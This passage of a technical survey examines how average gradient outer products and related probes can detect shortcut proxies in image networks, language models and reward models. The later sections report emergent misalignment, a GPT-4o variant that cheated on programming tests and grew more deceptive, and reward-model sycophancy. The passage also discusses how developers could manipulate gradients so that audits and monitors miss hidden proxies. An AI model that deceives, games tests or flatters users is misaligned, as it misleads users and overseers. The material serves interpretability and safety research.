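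Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the explanations contain useful information that people fail to see. For each planted proxy, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to identify, from a single explanation, which kind of network it came from, and tested the classifier on new networks. On simple drawings of shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right on images that did not contain the proxy.

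So a program may be able to use signs that people miss. But the classifier learned from networks with the same proxy that it later had to detect. An inspector who doesn't know the proxy can't train such networks, and the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognize a different proxy.

Clean reference networks are easier to specify in principle. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, looked for loops of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. They trained 70 networks on ordinary photographs and 70 on each of six versions with perturbations added to create shortcuts. The average persistence of the loops, a measure of how clearly they stand out, differed between the clean networks and each altered group. But a difference between group averages does not show how often the test would misjudge a single network, and the loops do not identify the proxy. At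 best, an inspector could use such a test to choose which networks to search more closely.

### Using the AGOP to explain single pictures

The AGOP gives one map for a whole dataset, but an inspector often wants to know why a network gave a particular answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, proposes combining this map with the gradient for a single picture. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the square root of that pixel's entry on the AGOP's diagonal, scaled so that the largest factor is 1. This suppresses pixels that are influential in one picture but rarely matter in others.

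Katakam tested the method on 8-by-8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determined the class, and on rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects. The scores below measure the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the correct ones. Integrated gradients is an established method that adds up slopes along a path from a black image to the picture.

| Task | Random map | Integrated gradients | Gradient weighted by the AGOP | AGOP diagonal alone |
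|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape adds to the background | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| Shape multiplies the background | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.061 | 0.540 | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.149 |

The AGOP improved the maps considerably when the shape stayed in one place. When the shape moved, the AGOP's diagonal alone was barely better than random, because averaging spread its weight over all the shape's positions.

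Katakam reports that the weighted method beat integrated gradients by 18% on the rendered scenes, but both scored below a random map. The diagonal alone scored slightly better than random overall, but its brightest pixel did not fall on a relevant object in any of the 500 pictures. All the methods did poorly when the label was an XOR of pixel values. Katakam attributes this to gradients that cancel on average, but squared gradients do not cancel. The diagonal's brightest pixel was on the shape in about half of the XOR images, more often than any other method's.

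The experiments are also a limited test of shortcut detection. The networks were small, and the method used only the diagonal of the AGOP. In the one condition with a misleading background, the network's accuracy was only about 50%, so there was no successful shortcut to explain. Weighting by the AGOP might help show how a common proxy affected a particular answer, but it could make a rare proxy harder to see because it suppresses pixels that seldom matter.

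### What certification would require

A network may still have a shortcut even if none of these searches finds one. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a dataset of preferred and rejected answers used to evaluate reward models. In one part of it, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. They note that this part might contain no surface cues, or might contain cues that their patterns could not express.

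A clean result is less reassuring the more often the detector misses shortcuts. Suppose 30% of the networks tested rely on a serious proxy, and a detector flags 75% of these and 20% of the others. About 12% of the networks that pass would still rely on a serious proxy. Nobody has a good estimate of the detection rate for unknown proxies, because tests with planted or published proxies measure performance only on proxies people have already thought of.

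An inspector could use the AGOP to certify a network only if they had a complete description of the intended rule and could check that the network responded to nothing else. This was possible in the worked example, but it is not possible for a melanoma network. The check would also have to cover inputs outside the sample and account for gradients that are saturated, shared between duplicated features, or deliberately manipulated.

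Ruling out one particular shortcut is easier than ruling out all of them. For example, a melanoma network that receives only the pixels inside the lesion's outline cannot use ink on the surrounding skin, whatever it learned in training. It could still use ink on the lesion, the camera's color balance, or the shape of the outline.

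## When average gradients mislead

A change of units can distort the AGOP's ranking, and so can a feature that matters only on rare inputs. Other problems arise even when the features are common and share a scale. The slopes at the training examples may not show what the network depends on, which affects premise 2, and a correct direction may still be hard to name, which affects premise 4.

### Features that never come apart

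Suppose that a proxy x₁ and the intended feature x₂ are equal in every training example. Then every model of the form

f = ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂

gives the same outputs on the training data and on new data from the same source. No accuracy score on such data can distinguish a model that uses only the proxy (a = 1) from one that ignores it (a = 0). The gradient can, because it is (a, 1 − a) at every example. With a = 0.9, the AGOP's diagonal entries are 0.81 and 0.01. If the two features later take opposite signs, the output is 0.8x₁, so the model follows the proxy, as the matrix suggested. This is the method's main promise: it can reveal a preference that the model's behavior on the training data cannot.

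The objection is that the training data do not determine a. For a linear model, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, which here always lies along (1, 1). Both weights change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A model that starts at zero ends with a = ½. A model that starts with weights 0.4 and −0.4 ends with 0.9 and 0.1, although training did not favor the proxy.

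The AGOP still describes that model correctly, since the model will follow the proxy if the features disagree. But the origin of the preference matters, because a preference that comes from the random starting weights may disappear or reverse when the model is retrained. Such a preference is also no evidence for premise 3, that training itself favors simple proxies.

Training favors one of two duplicates if their scales differ. If x₁ is always three times x₂ and the correct output is x₂, a linear model that starts at zero learns the weights 0.3 and 0.1. The proxy, x₁, then supplies 90% of the output. This preference results from learning, and it would recur in every run that started at zero.

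Random initialization can affect the final model even when the starting weights are small. In the model f = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, with x₁ = x₂, each training step multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor. If they start at 0.03 and 0.01, their ratio stays at 3, and the model ends with a = 0.9. The most direct way to distinguish the effects of learning from those of initialization is therefore to train several networks from different random starts and check whether the same direction keeps its place in the ranking.

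A minority group also helps, because it lets the data determine a. If x₁ and x₂ are signs that disagree in 1% of the examples, a linear model with squared error learns the difference between their weights 99 times more slowly than it learns their sum. If training stops early, the difference can still come mostly from the starting weights.

### Directions the data never take

Real inputs vary little along many directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images each contain 3,072 numbers. They study a network with one hidden layer, a fixed second layer and data that lie entirely in a subspace. Training never changes the part of the first layer's weights perpendicular to that subspace, so the network keeps responding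 to perpendicular directions as it did before training.

With standard starting weights, the part of the gradient outside the data's subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least √(kℓ/2md), where k of the m neurons are active and ℓ of the d input directions are unused. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, the bound is about 0.35, regardless of the labels or the length of training. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when the unused directions sufficiently outnumber the neurons, small changes along a single unused direction can reverse the network's answers. That direction is a combination of random starting weights, so it would look like noise to someone who found it in the AGOP.

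Smaller starting weights and weight decay both shrink these slopes. Weight decay shrinks the untrained part of the weights by the same factor at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, 37% of that part remains after 20,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. An inspector therefore has more reason to suspect that an unfamiliar direction is left over from the starting weights if the network trained briefly or without weight decay.

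The same problem arises inside a network. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) point out in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* that later layers train only on the activations that earlier layers produce, so the random starting weights largely determine how they respond to any other activations. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the slopes became concentrated in the main directions of the activations during training, which supports premise 1, but remained spread over substantially more directions than the activations.

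Some researchers think that explanations should ignore how a model behaves outside the data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares the models βx₂ and βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) on data in which x₂ always equals δx₁. The term in parentheses is zero on these data, so the models give identical outputs, and the paper requires their explanations to be identical too. All four gradient-based methods it tested gave x₁ a score of zero in one model but not in the other, which the paper counts as an error.

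That difference is useful for finding shortcuts because the models will disagree as soon as the relation between x₁ and x₂ breaks. The paper defines its criterion by the data the model will meet in deployment, which it approximates with an evaluation set. The criterion therefore suits a model whose deployment data resemble that set, but someone looking for shortcuts is worried that they will not. The paper also requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the output once the others are known. If x₁ and x₂ are exact duplicates, each determines the other, so strictly both must score zero.

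Another response is to train the network so that its off-data slopes are small. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain that penalizing the size of the gradient does this because only the slopes along the data are needed to fit the labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a moderate penalty made the networks less sensitive to changes away from the data while leaving their sensitivity to changes along it roughly constant. A much stronger penalty reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply.

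Such a penalty makes the gradients easier to read, but it also changes the network. For the duplicated features, it favors a = ½, which minimizes a² + (1 − a)², so the network would use the proxy and the intended feature equally. It also doesn't remove proxies in general. Srinivas and colleagues show that an ideal classifier has no slope along "distractors", which they define as parts of the input independent of the label. Ink that predicts melanoma is not independent of the label, so by this definition it counts as signal.

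### Decisive features with almost no slope

A network can depend heavily on a feature and yet have almost no slope along it. Take

f = tanh(5x₁) + 0.1x₂,

where both inputs are +1 or −1. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, an effect called *saturation*. At x₁ = ±1 the slope along x₁ is only about 0.0009, so the AGOP's entry for x₁ is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.01 for x₂. But reversing x₁ changes the output by 2, and reversing x₂ changes it by 0.2. The sign of the output always matches x₁, although x₂ has an entry about 12,000 times larger. Standardizing the inputs does not help, because both already have a variance of 1.

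*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example in which a feature changes the output by 0.993 but the slope at the end is 0.034. It points out that saturation can mislead any method that uses only the slope at the input.

When the flat part is at the very end of the network, the easiest remedy is to take slopes of the *logits* instead of the probabilities. Logits are the scores that most classifiers compute for each class and then turn into probabilities. With two classes, the slope of a probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The AGOP squares the slopes, so the AGOP of the probability gives a picture with p = 0.5 about 640 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. If ink makes a network confident, the pictures in which it had the most effect will hardly count.

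In the tanh example, the flat part is inside the network, so the inspector has to take slopes at a later layer. The slope with respect to the activation tanh(5x₁) is exactly 1, and the ranking is correct again. Finding the right layer is harder in a deep network, where different features may saturate at different depths.

One can also average the slope along a path. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the average slope of tanh(5x₁) is 0.9999. Squaring the averages gives entries of about 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, whereas squaring the slopes before averaging gives x₁ an entry of 3.3. But the path passes through values that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0, so it brings back the problem of unconstrained slopes. Averaging along a path also doesn't always work in practice, as Katakam's results for integrated gradients showed.

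Finally, one can compare the outputs at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. This suits a feature such as ink, which is either present or absent, but the inspector has to decide what to change. The AGOP, by contrast, ranks all directions at once, including combinations of inputs that nobody thought to test.

### Changing the gradients but not the answers

Gradients of logits can also mislead. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this can give the logits' gradients any structure.

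For example, suppose a network's melanoma logit is 2x₁, where x₁ is the ink, and its benign logit is 0. Adding 100x₂ to both, where x₂ is a pixel in the corner, changes no diagnosis, but the AGOP of the melanoma logit now has an entry of 10,000 for the corner and 4 for the ink. Subtracting one logit from the other before taking the gradient removes the added term. Anyone inspecting a two-class network should therefore use this difference, which avoids both the final saturation and this distortion.

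Subtraction cannot remove a rapid ripple that affects only one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, fast sine wave to the loss. A wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and an angular frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. The cosine example of Tansley and colleagues shows that such a ripple can dominate an AGOP. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered copies of each input, then squaring the average, would remove most of the ripple.

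That remedy may fail against deliberate manipulation. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes image classifiers trained with an extra term that pushed their gradients toward an arbitrary patch in the top left corner. They were as accurate as classifiers trained normally, but gradient maps no longer explained their answers. SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image, also became uninterpretable, while the paper's own explanation method was relatively unaffected. The paper did not test the AGOP, but an average of gradients that all point to the same corner would point there too.

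A developer could also use saturation to hide a proxy. If the network's response to ink is a steep step between "no ink" and "ink", the slope of that response can be close to zero on every real picture. An AGOP audit is therefore weak evidence about a network whose developer wanted it to pass.

Ordinary training is not designed to produce misleading gradients, and the gradients of ordinary networks often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also model what pictures of each class look like. On CIFAR-100, they found that training a network to model the pictures better made its gradients better at identifying pixels that the network could do without. Its gradients also identified the pixels that an ordinary network could do without better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This is useful, but it suggests that a convincing gradient map can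 partly reflect the data rather than the network being inspected.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong place

Gradients can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked the pixels of each picture by the size of their gradients. They trained new networks on pictures that kept only the highest-ranked pixels or only the lowest-ranked ones. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when the pictures kept fewer than 40% of their pixels, networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels did worse than networks trained on the lowest-ranked ones. On pictures of house numbers, the highest-ranked pixels were more useful, as one would expect.

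This test measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, not exactly how much the original network used them. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each picture determined the class. Each picture had two blocks, stacked in random order. One held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a patch with no information about the class. The trained networks classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blanking out the patch almost never changed a prediction, but the gradients highlighted both blocks.

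Shah and colleagues call it *feature leakage* when the gradient for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they always put the digit in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block. They also analyze a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. They prove that, in this setting, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have equally large slopes at every position where the signal sometimes appears and zero slope at positions where it never does.

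Leakage is a serious problem for explaining a single picture, but less so for the AGOP, which describes the whole dataset. In the theorem's setting, the average would correctly pick out every position that the network can use, but it could not show what the network detects there. If ink appears in some pictures at the same position as the lesion in others, the network could be detecting either one when that region is highlighted.

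Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs showed much less leakage, and their highest-ranked pixels were the more useful ones on all four image datasets. Srinivas and colleagues later suggested that this happens because such training makes a network less sensitive to distractors and to changes that move an input away from the data. They tested this on handwritten digits with an added letter A that carried no information. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a network trained to withstand misleading changes.

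### Naming a direction

Even a correct AGOP may not have eigenvectors that correspond to recognizable features. In the worked example, the AGOP of the intended rule, x₂x₃, has equal diagonal entries for the two inputs. In a sample of 2,500 examples, the off-diagonal entry between them will typically be about 0.02 or −0.02 by chance, instead of zero. Any nonzero off-diagonal entry, however small, makes the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), each an equal mixture of the two features.

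The two eigenvectors still span the correct plane, so an inspector should group eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues and look within their span for directions that are easier to interpret, such as ones that involve few inputs. This doesn't help if the network always combines two features in the same proportions. For the duplicated features with a = ½, the matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector (1, 1), so it doesn't distinguish the proxy from the intended feature.

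Some properties do not correspond to a single direction. Suppose that u measures how red or green a mark is, v measures how blue or yellow it is, and the network responds to u² + v², which measures how colorful the mark is. The gradient is (2u, 2v), so if all hues are equally common, the AGOP gives u and v equal weight. An inspector who compared the pictures furthest along u would see vivid red marks at one end and vivid green ones at the other, and might conclude that the network distinguishes red from green, although it treats them the same.

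The effect of a proxy can also depend on context. If ink raises the melanoma score on light skin and lowers it on dark skin, its slopes have opposite signs in the two groups. The AGOP still detects the ink, but not the reversal. Computing the average gradient separately for each group would show the reversal, if the inspector thought to divide the pictures by skin tone.

Marks that move around the picture are harder still to detect, because they blur the AGOP's diagonal, as in Katakam's test with a moving shape. If a network responds to a mark in the same way everywhere, the full matrix's entry for two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them. Apart from effects at the edges, the eigenvectors are then waves across the whole picture, so an inspector would see stripes instead of the mark. For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, researchers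 have computed the AGOP over small patches instead. A detector for a small mark could then appear as one direction in the space of patches, wherever the mark was.

### What an intervention can catch

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the effect on probabilities or accuracy when testing a network by changing its inputs, because a change in a single logit may mean nothing. In the corner-pixel example, changing the pixel would leave every probability the same and expose the false alarm. A small ripple would also have almost no effect. In the two-block pictures, blanking out the patch exposed the leakage. If an inspector had wrongly named a direction "redness", turning red marks green would show the mistake.

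Interventions can also separate duplicated features if it is possible to edit one without the other. With a = 0.9, reversing x₁ changes the output by 1.8 and reversing x₂ changes it by 0.2. This confirms that the network relies mostly on x₁, but only further training runs can show whether that preference came from learning or initialization.

A proxy that the AGOP has missed is harder to catch. Reversing x₁ in the saturated example would show that it determines the answer, but its tiny AGOP entry gives an inspector no reason to try. The same is true of a proxy that a developer has hidden behind a steep step. An intervention can confirm such a proxy only if the inspector already suspects it, so interventions alone cannot support premise 4.

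Testing one property at a time can also miss proxies that substitute for each other. If a network outputs "melanoma" whenever it detects ink or a ruler, removing only one of them from a picture that contains both does not change the output. The inspector would have to remove both, or add each one separately to a picture of a harmless mole that has neither.

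## Applying the idea inside language models

In a photograph, each input number belongs to a fixed place and can rise or fall slightly, so a direction in the input can correspond to something visible, such as a more violet corner. Text has neither property. A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a list with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Raising the entry for "never" by a small amount doesn't produce any text, so the slope with respect to that entry describes an input that cannot occur. The same word can also appear at position 5 in one text and position 50 in another, so an average over many texts mixes unrelated uses. (The modular arithmetic task used similar lists, but each position always had the same role.)

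The same calculation makes more sense inside the model. Each layer turns a token's list into activations that also reflect the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each token has 4,096 activations at every layer. An inspector can choose one output, such as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and differentiate it with respect to the last token's activations while keeping the other tokens' activations fixed. The AGOP of these gradients has about 17 million entries, which a computer can easily handle. The matrix describes only the chosen output, so a different pair of words would give a different matrix.

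### Fitting a detector to every layer

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin use the AGOP differently, in a method that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in February 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that they used it to look for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. For each concept, the method has these steps:

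1. Collect prompts that involve the concept and prompts that do not, and label them 1 and 0. For "conspiracy theorist", the team used 100 of each.
2. Run the language model on every prompt and record the last token's activations at each layer.
3. At each layer, fit a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) that predicts the label from these activations.
4. Take the top eigenvectors of that RFM's AGOP as the layer's *concept directions*.
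5. Measure each prompt's activations along these directions, and join the measurements from all layers into one list.
6. Fit a final predictor to the list, using linear regression or another RFM.

With 32 layers and three directions per layer, the final predictor receives 96 numbers instead of 131,072, which helps a lot when there are only 200 labeled prompts. Unlike a linear probe, an RFM can also detect a concept that depends on several directions together, like the product x₂x₃ in the worked example.

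### Detecting hallucinations and toxic text

The team tested the detectors on *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and on toxic text. In HaluEval and FAVA, the task is to tell whether a text contains a hallucination. In HaluEval-Wild, it is to sort questions that tend to provoke hallucinations into six categories. ToxicChat contains conversations with chatbots, and its results are F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic examples a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 1. These are the results for detectors that read Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and for two models that simply answered the question:

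| Method | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM at each layer, combined by an RFM | 93.8% | 68.4% | 64.5% | 0.722 |
| Logistic regression at each layer, combined by logistic regression | 93.5% | 61.4% | 66.7% | 0.682 |
| RFM at the best single layer | 91.6% | 63.9% | 70.2% | 0.566 |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 39.9% | 0.426 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% | 0.544 |

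The detectors usually did much better than the models' own answers, but most of the advantage did not come from the AGOP. Logistic regression was almost as good as RFMs on HaluEval. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, using linear regression at both stages scored 0.754 on ToxicChat, while using RFMs at both scored 0.751. A model that other researchers trained specifically for ToxicChat scored 0.772. On FAVA, the gap between the RFM detector and GPT-4o was smaller than the uncertainty in either result.

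The comparison also favors the detectors, because they trained on labeled examples from each benchmark. A detector can also learn a shortcut. If a benchmark's invented answers were usually longer, it could score well by detecting length. The team partly addressed this by reusing directions from HaluEval's question-answering task to detect hallucinations in HaluEval's more general examples. The best combination was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for prompting Llama.

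Simpler probes can also work on new kinds of data. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained linear probes for 18 signs of misaligned reasoning. The probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks outside the training distribution. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Whose gradients are they?

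This method uses the AGOP of the detector, not of the language model. Like a probe, the detector can find a concept that the activations store but the model's output does not depend on. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the researchers' conclusion that models "know more than they express in responses".

Steering provides some evidence about whether a model uses a concept direction. The team added a multiple of each direction to the activations, which changed what the model wrote. For example, models rewrote Python programs in JavaScript, and product reviews moved gradually from negative to positive. The output can therefore respond to these directions, but adding a large multiple can exaggerate how strongly it normally responds. In the two-activation melanoma network with f = 2b, suppose that a detector for the lesion,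 a, finds the slightly wrong direction (0.995, 0.1). Moving 30 units along it raises b by 3 and f by 6, which turns every output of −2 into +4. The lesion would seem to control the diagnosis, although the whole effect came from the small error in the direction.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether such readings could warn of harmful behavior before it happens. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified a prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for the model's future behavior reached only 0.801. That probe's accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In Gemma-3-27B, steering with emotion directions looked less specific once they compared it with steering toward unrelated subjects such as cats and weather.

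An inspector could take a concept direction v from the detector and compute vᵀAv, where A is the AGOP of the language model's own output. This would measure how strongly the output responds to the concept, much as Janizek and colleagues did for words in a medical model. But the inspector would still have to name the concept and label prompts for it, so the method is suited to confirming a suspected influence, not to discovering new ones. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that his team uses "bait for the right species of fish", whereas searching without labels is like fishing with a big net.

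### A single direction for misbehavior

Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset, come closer to discovery because researchers can compare the model before and after training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It resembles a shortcut in that the training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a much broader one, and the model learned something closer to the broad rule.

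Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that controls this behavior. They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model's activations made it misaligned. Removing the direction from several misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers removed it by replacing the activations h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the direction scaled to unit length. Directions from models with different training data were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

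*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compared the broad solution with a narrow one, trained with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. The broad solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. This suggests that the broad rule was easier to learn, as premise 3 predicts. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that different harmful datasets changed the weights in similar directions.

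Later work found that the shared direction depends on the format of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, included insecure code and rewrote advice and opinions as code while keeping their content. One dataset contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The similarities below are averages across layers:

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
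|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned. An inspector who relied on one universal direction could therefore miss some misaligned models and make others worse. Fomin and colleagues found a similar failure in monitoring. Their direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original, but it flagged none of the 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe response.

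Li and colleagues also predicted where misbehavior would appear. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average of the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers from the fine-tuned model, and the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may partly explain the correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that they could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations before it. These predictions don't require examples of the failure, but they are useful only to someone who already suspects that the fine-tuning data are harmful.

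Some results may themselves reflect a proxy. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behavior.

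Soligo and colleagues knew how the models misbehaved before they found the direction, and they needed examples of misaligned answers to compute it.

### A feature that rises before the behavior

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study at OpenAI, relied less on labeled answers. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary can hold far more features than a layer has dimensions, which helps separate features in superposition. The researchers measured which of 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning, kept 1,000 of them, and steered GPT-4o with each one.

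The strongest feature was named the "toxic persona" because it responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models in the main comparison.

The feature also became more active before misaligned answers appeared. When the researchers mixed good and bad training answers, its activity rose substantially with only 5% bad answers, while the rate of misaligned answers on their main test was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive, according to other tests.

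This is close to what the shortcut argument implies should be possible, because the internal change was visible before the usual test could detect the behavior. However, Wang and colleagues had selected the feature using models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 features might have become suspicious, but the researchers note that they did not know how well the steering step would work without a known behavior to measure. They also cite a blind exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which some teams used sparse autoencoders to find a problem they did not know about in advance.

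### Reading the subject of the training data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 fine-tuned models without giving the investigator any hints about the subject of the fine-tuning. Twenty models had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

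Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the differences between their activations at a middle layer. To interpret this average, they converted it into likely words and used it to steer the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts were not about finance.

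A GPT-5 agent received these results and could send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. Another model graded its description of the training objective from 1 to 5:

| Evidence available to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

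A grade of 2 required only a broad finding. For emergent misalignment, recognizing either the subject or the bad advice was enough. The agent also knew that there was an objective to find, though not the subject of the training, so the 91% does not measure how well the method would distinguish altered models from normal ones.

The AGOP could miss this kind of trace. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the activations on every input, and the later layers compute a weighted sum w·h. The output changes by w·δ, but its gradient is still w, so the AGOP is unchanged. Comparing average activations before and after fine-tuning reveals the shift.

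Minder and colleagues confirmed that the models used the direction they had found. They replaced each fine-tuned model's activation along it with the original model's value. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. They concluded that the trace was probably a form of overfitting to a dataset in which every example had the same subject.

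The trace was much weaker under more realistic conditions. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent had an average grade above 2. General training for conversation left little or no detectable trace. A proxy learned during broad training may therefore be much harder to find than the subject of a narrow dataset.

### Length and agreement in reward models

Reward models are a more direct test of the shortcut argument. A *reward model* predicts how highly people, or another model, would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. The intended feature is the answer's quality, while length and agreement with the user are common proxies. Because a reward model outputs a single score, an inspector can compute its AGOP without choosing which words to compare.

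Agreement with the user can largely determine a reward model's score when it predicts the training labels. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), researchers paired the phrase "Yes, you are right" with correct answers in the training data. The ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 0.47, slightly below the 0.49 of a model that scored at random. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), researchers also added a flattering opening to the training data, and a standard reward model's performance fell by 11.4 points on similar data and 5.8 points on different data. These studies show that reward models can learn such a shortcut, but the researchers planted the phrases themselves.

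*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five existing reward models on questions that they answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. All five scored wrong answers significantly higher when the user suggested them. In the activations, the bias lay along the same direction as the reward signal, so simple linear corrections did not work well. If the directions for quality and agreement were 20 degrees apart, removing the agreement direction would shrink the quality direction to 34% of its length. It would also be difficult to separate them with an AGOP, because a single eigenvector with a large eigenvalue could contain both.

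The AGOP's diagonal also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward was a weighted sum of ratings for named behaviors, fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that followed a set of written principles. The weight on *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, although the principles discourage it. Suppose the weights are 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for sycophancy. The AGOP's diagonal is (4, 0.25), and it would be the same if the weight on sycophancy were −0.5. Only the off-diagonal entry would change, from 1 to −1, so an inspector needs either the full matrix or the average gradient. In the paper, the weights revealed the proxy before deployment, but only because sycophancy was already on the list of behaviors.

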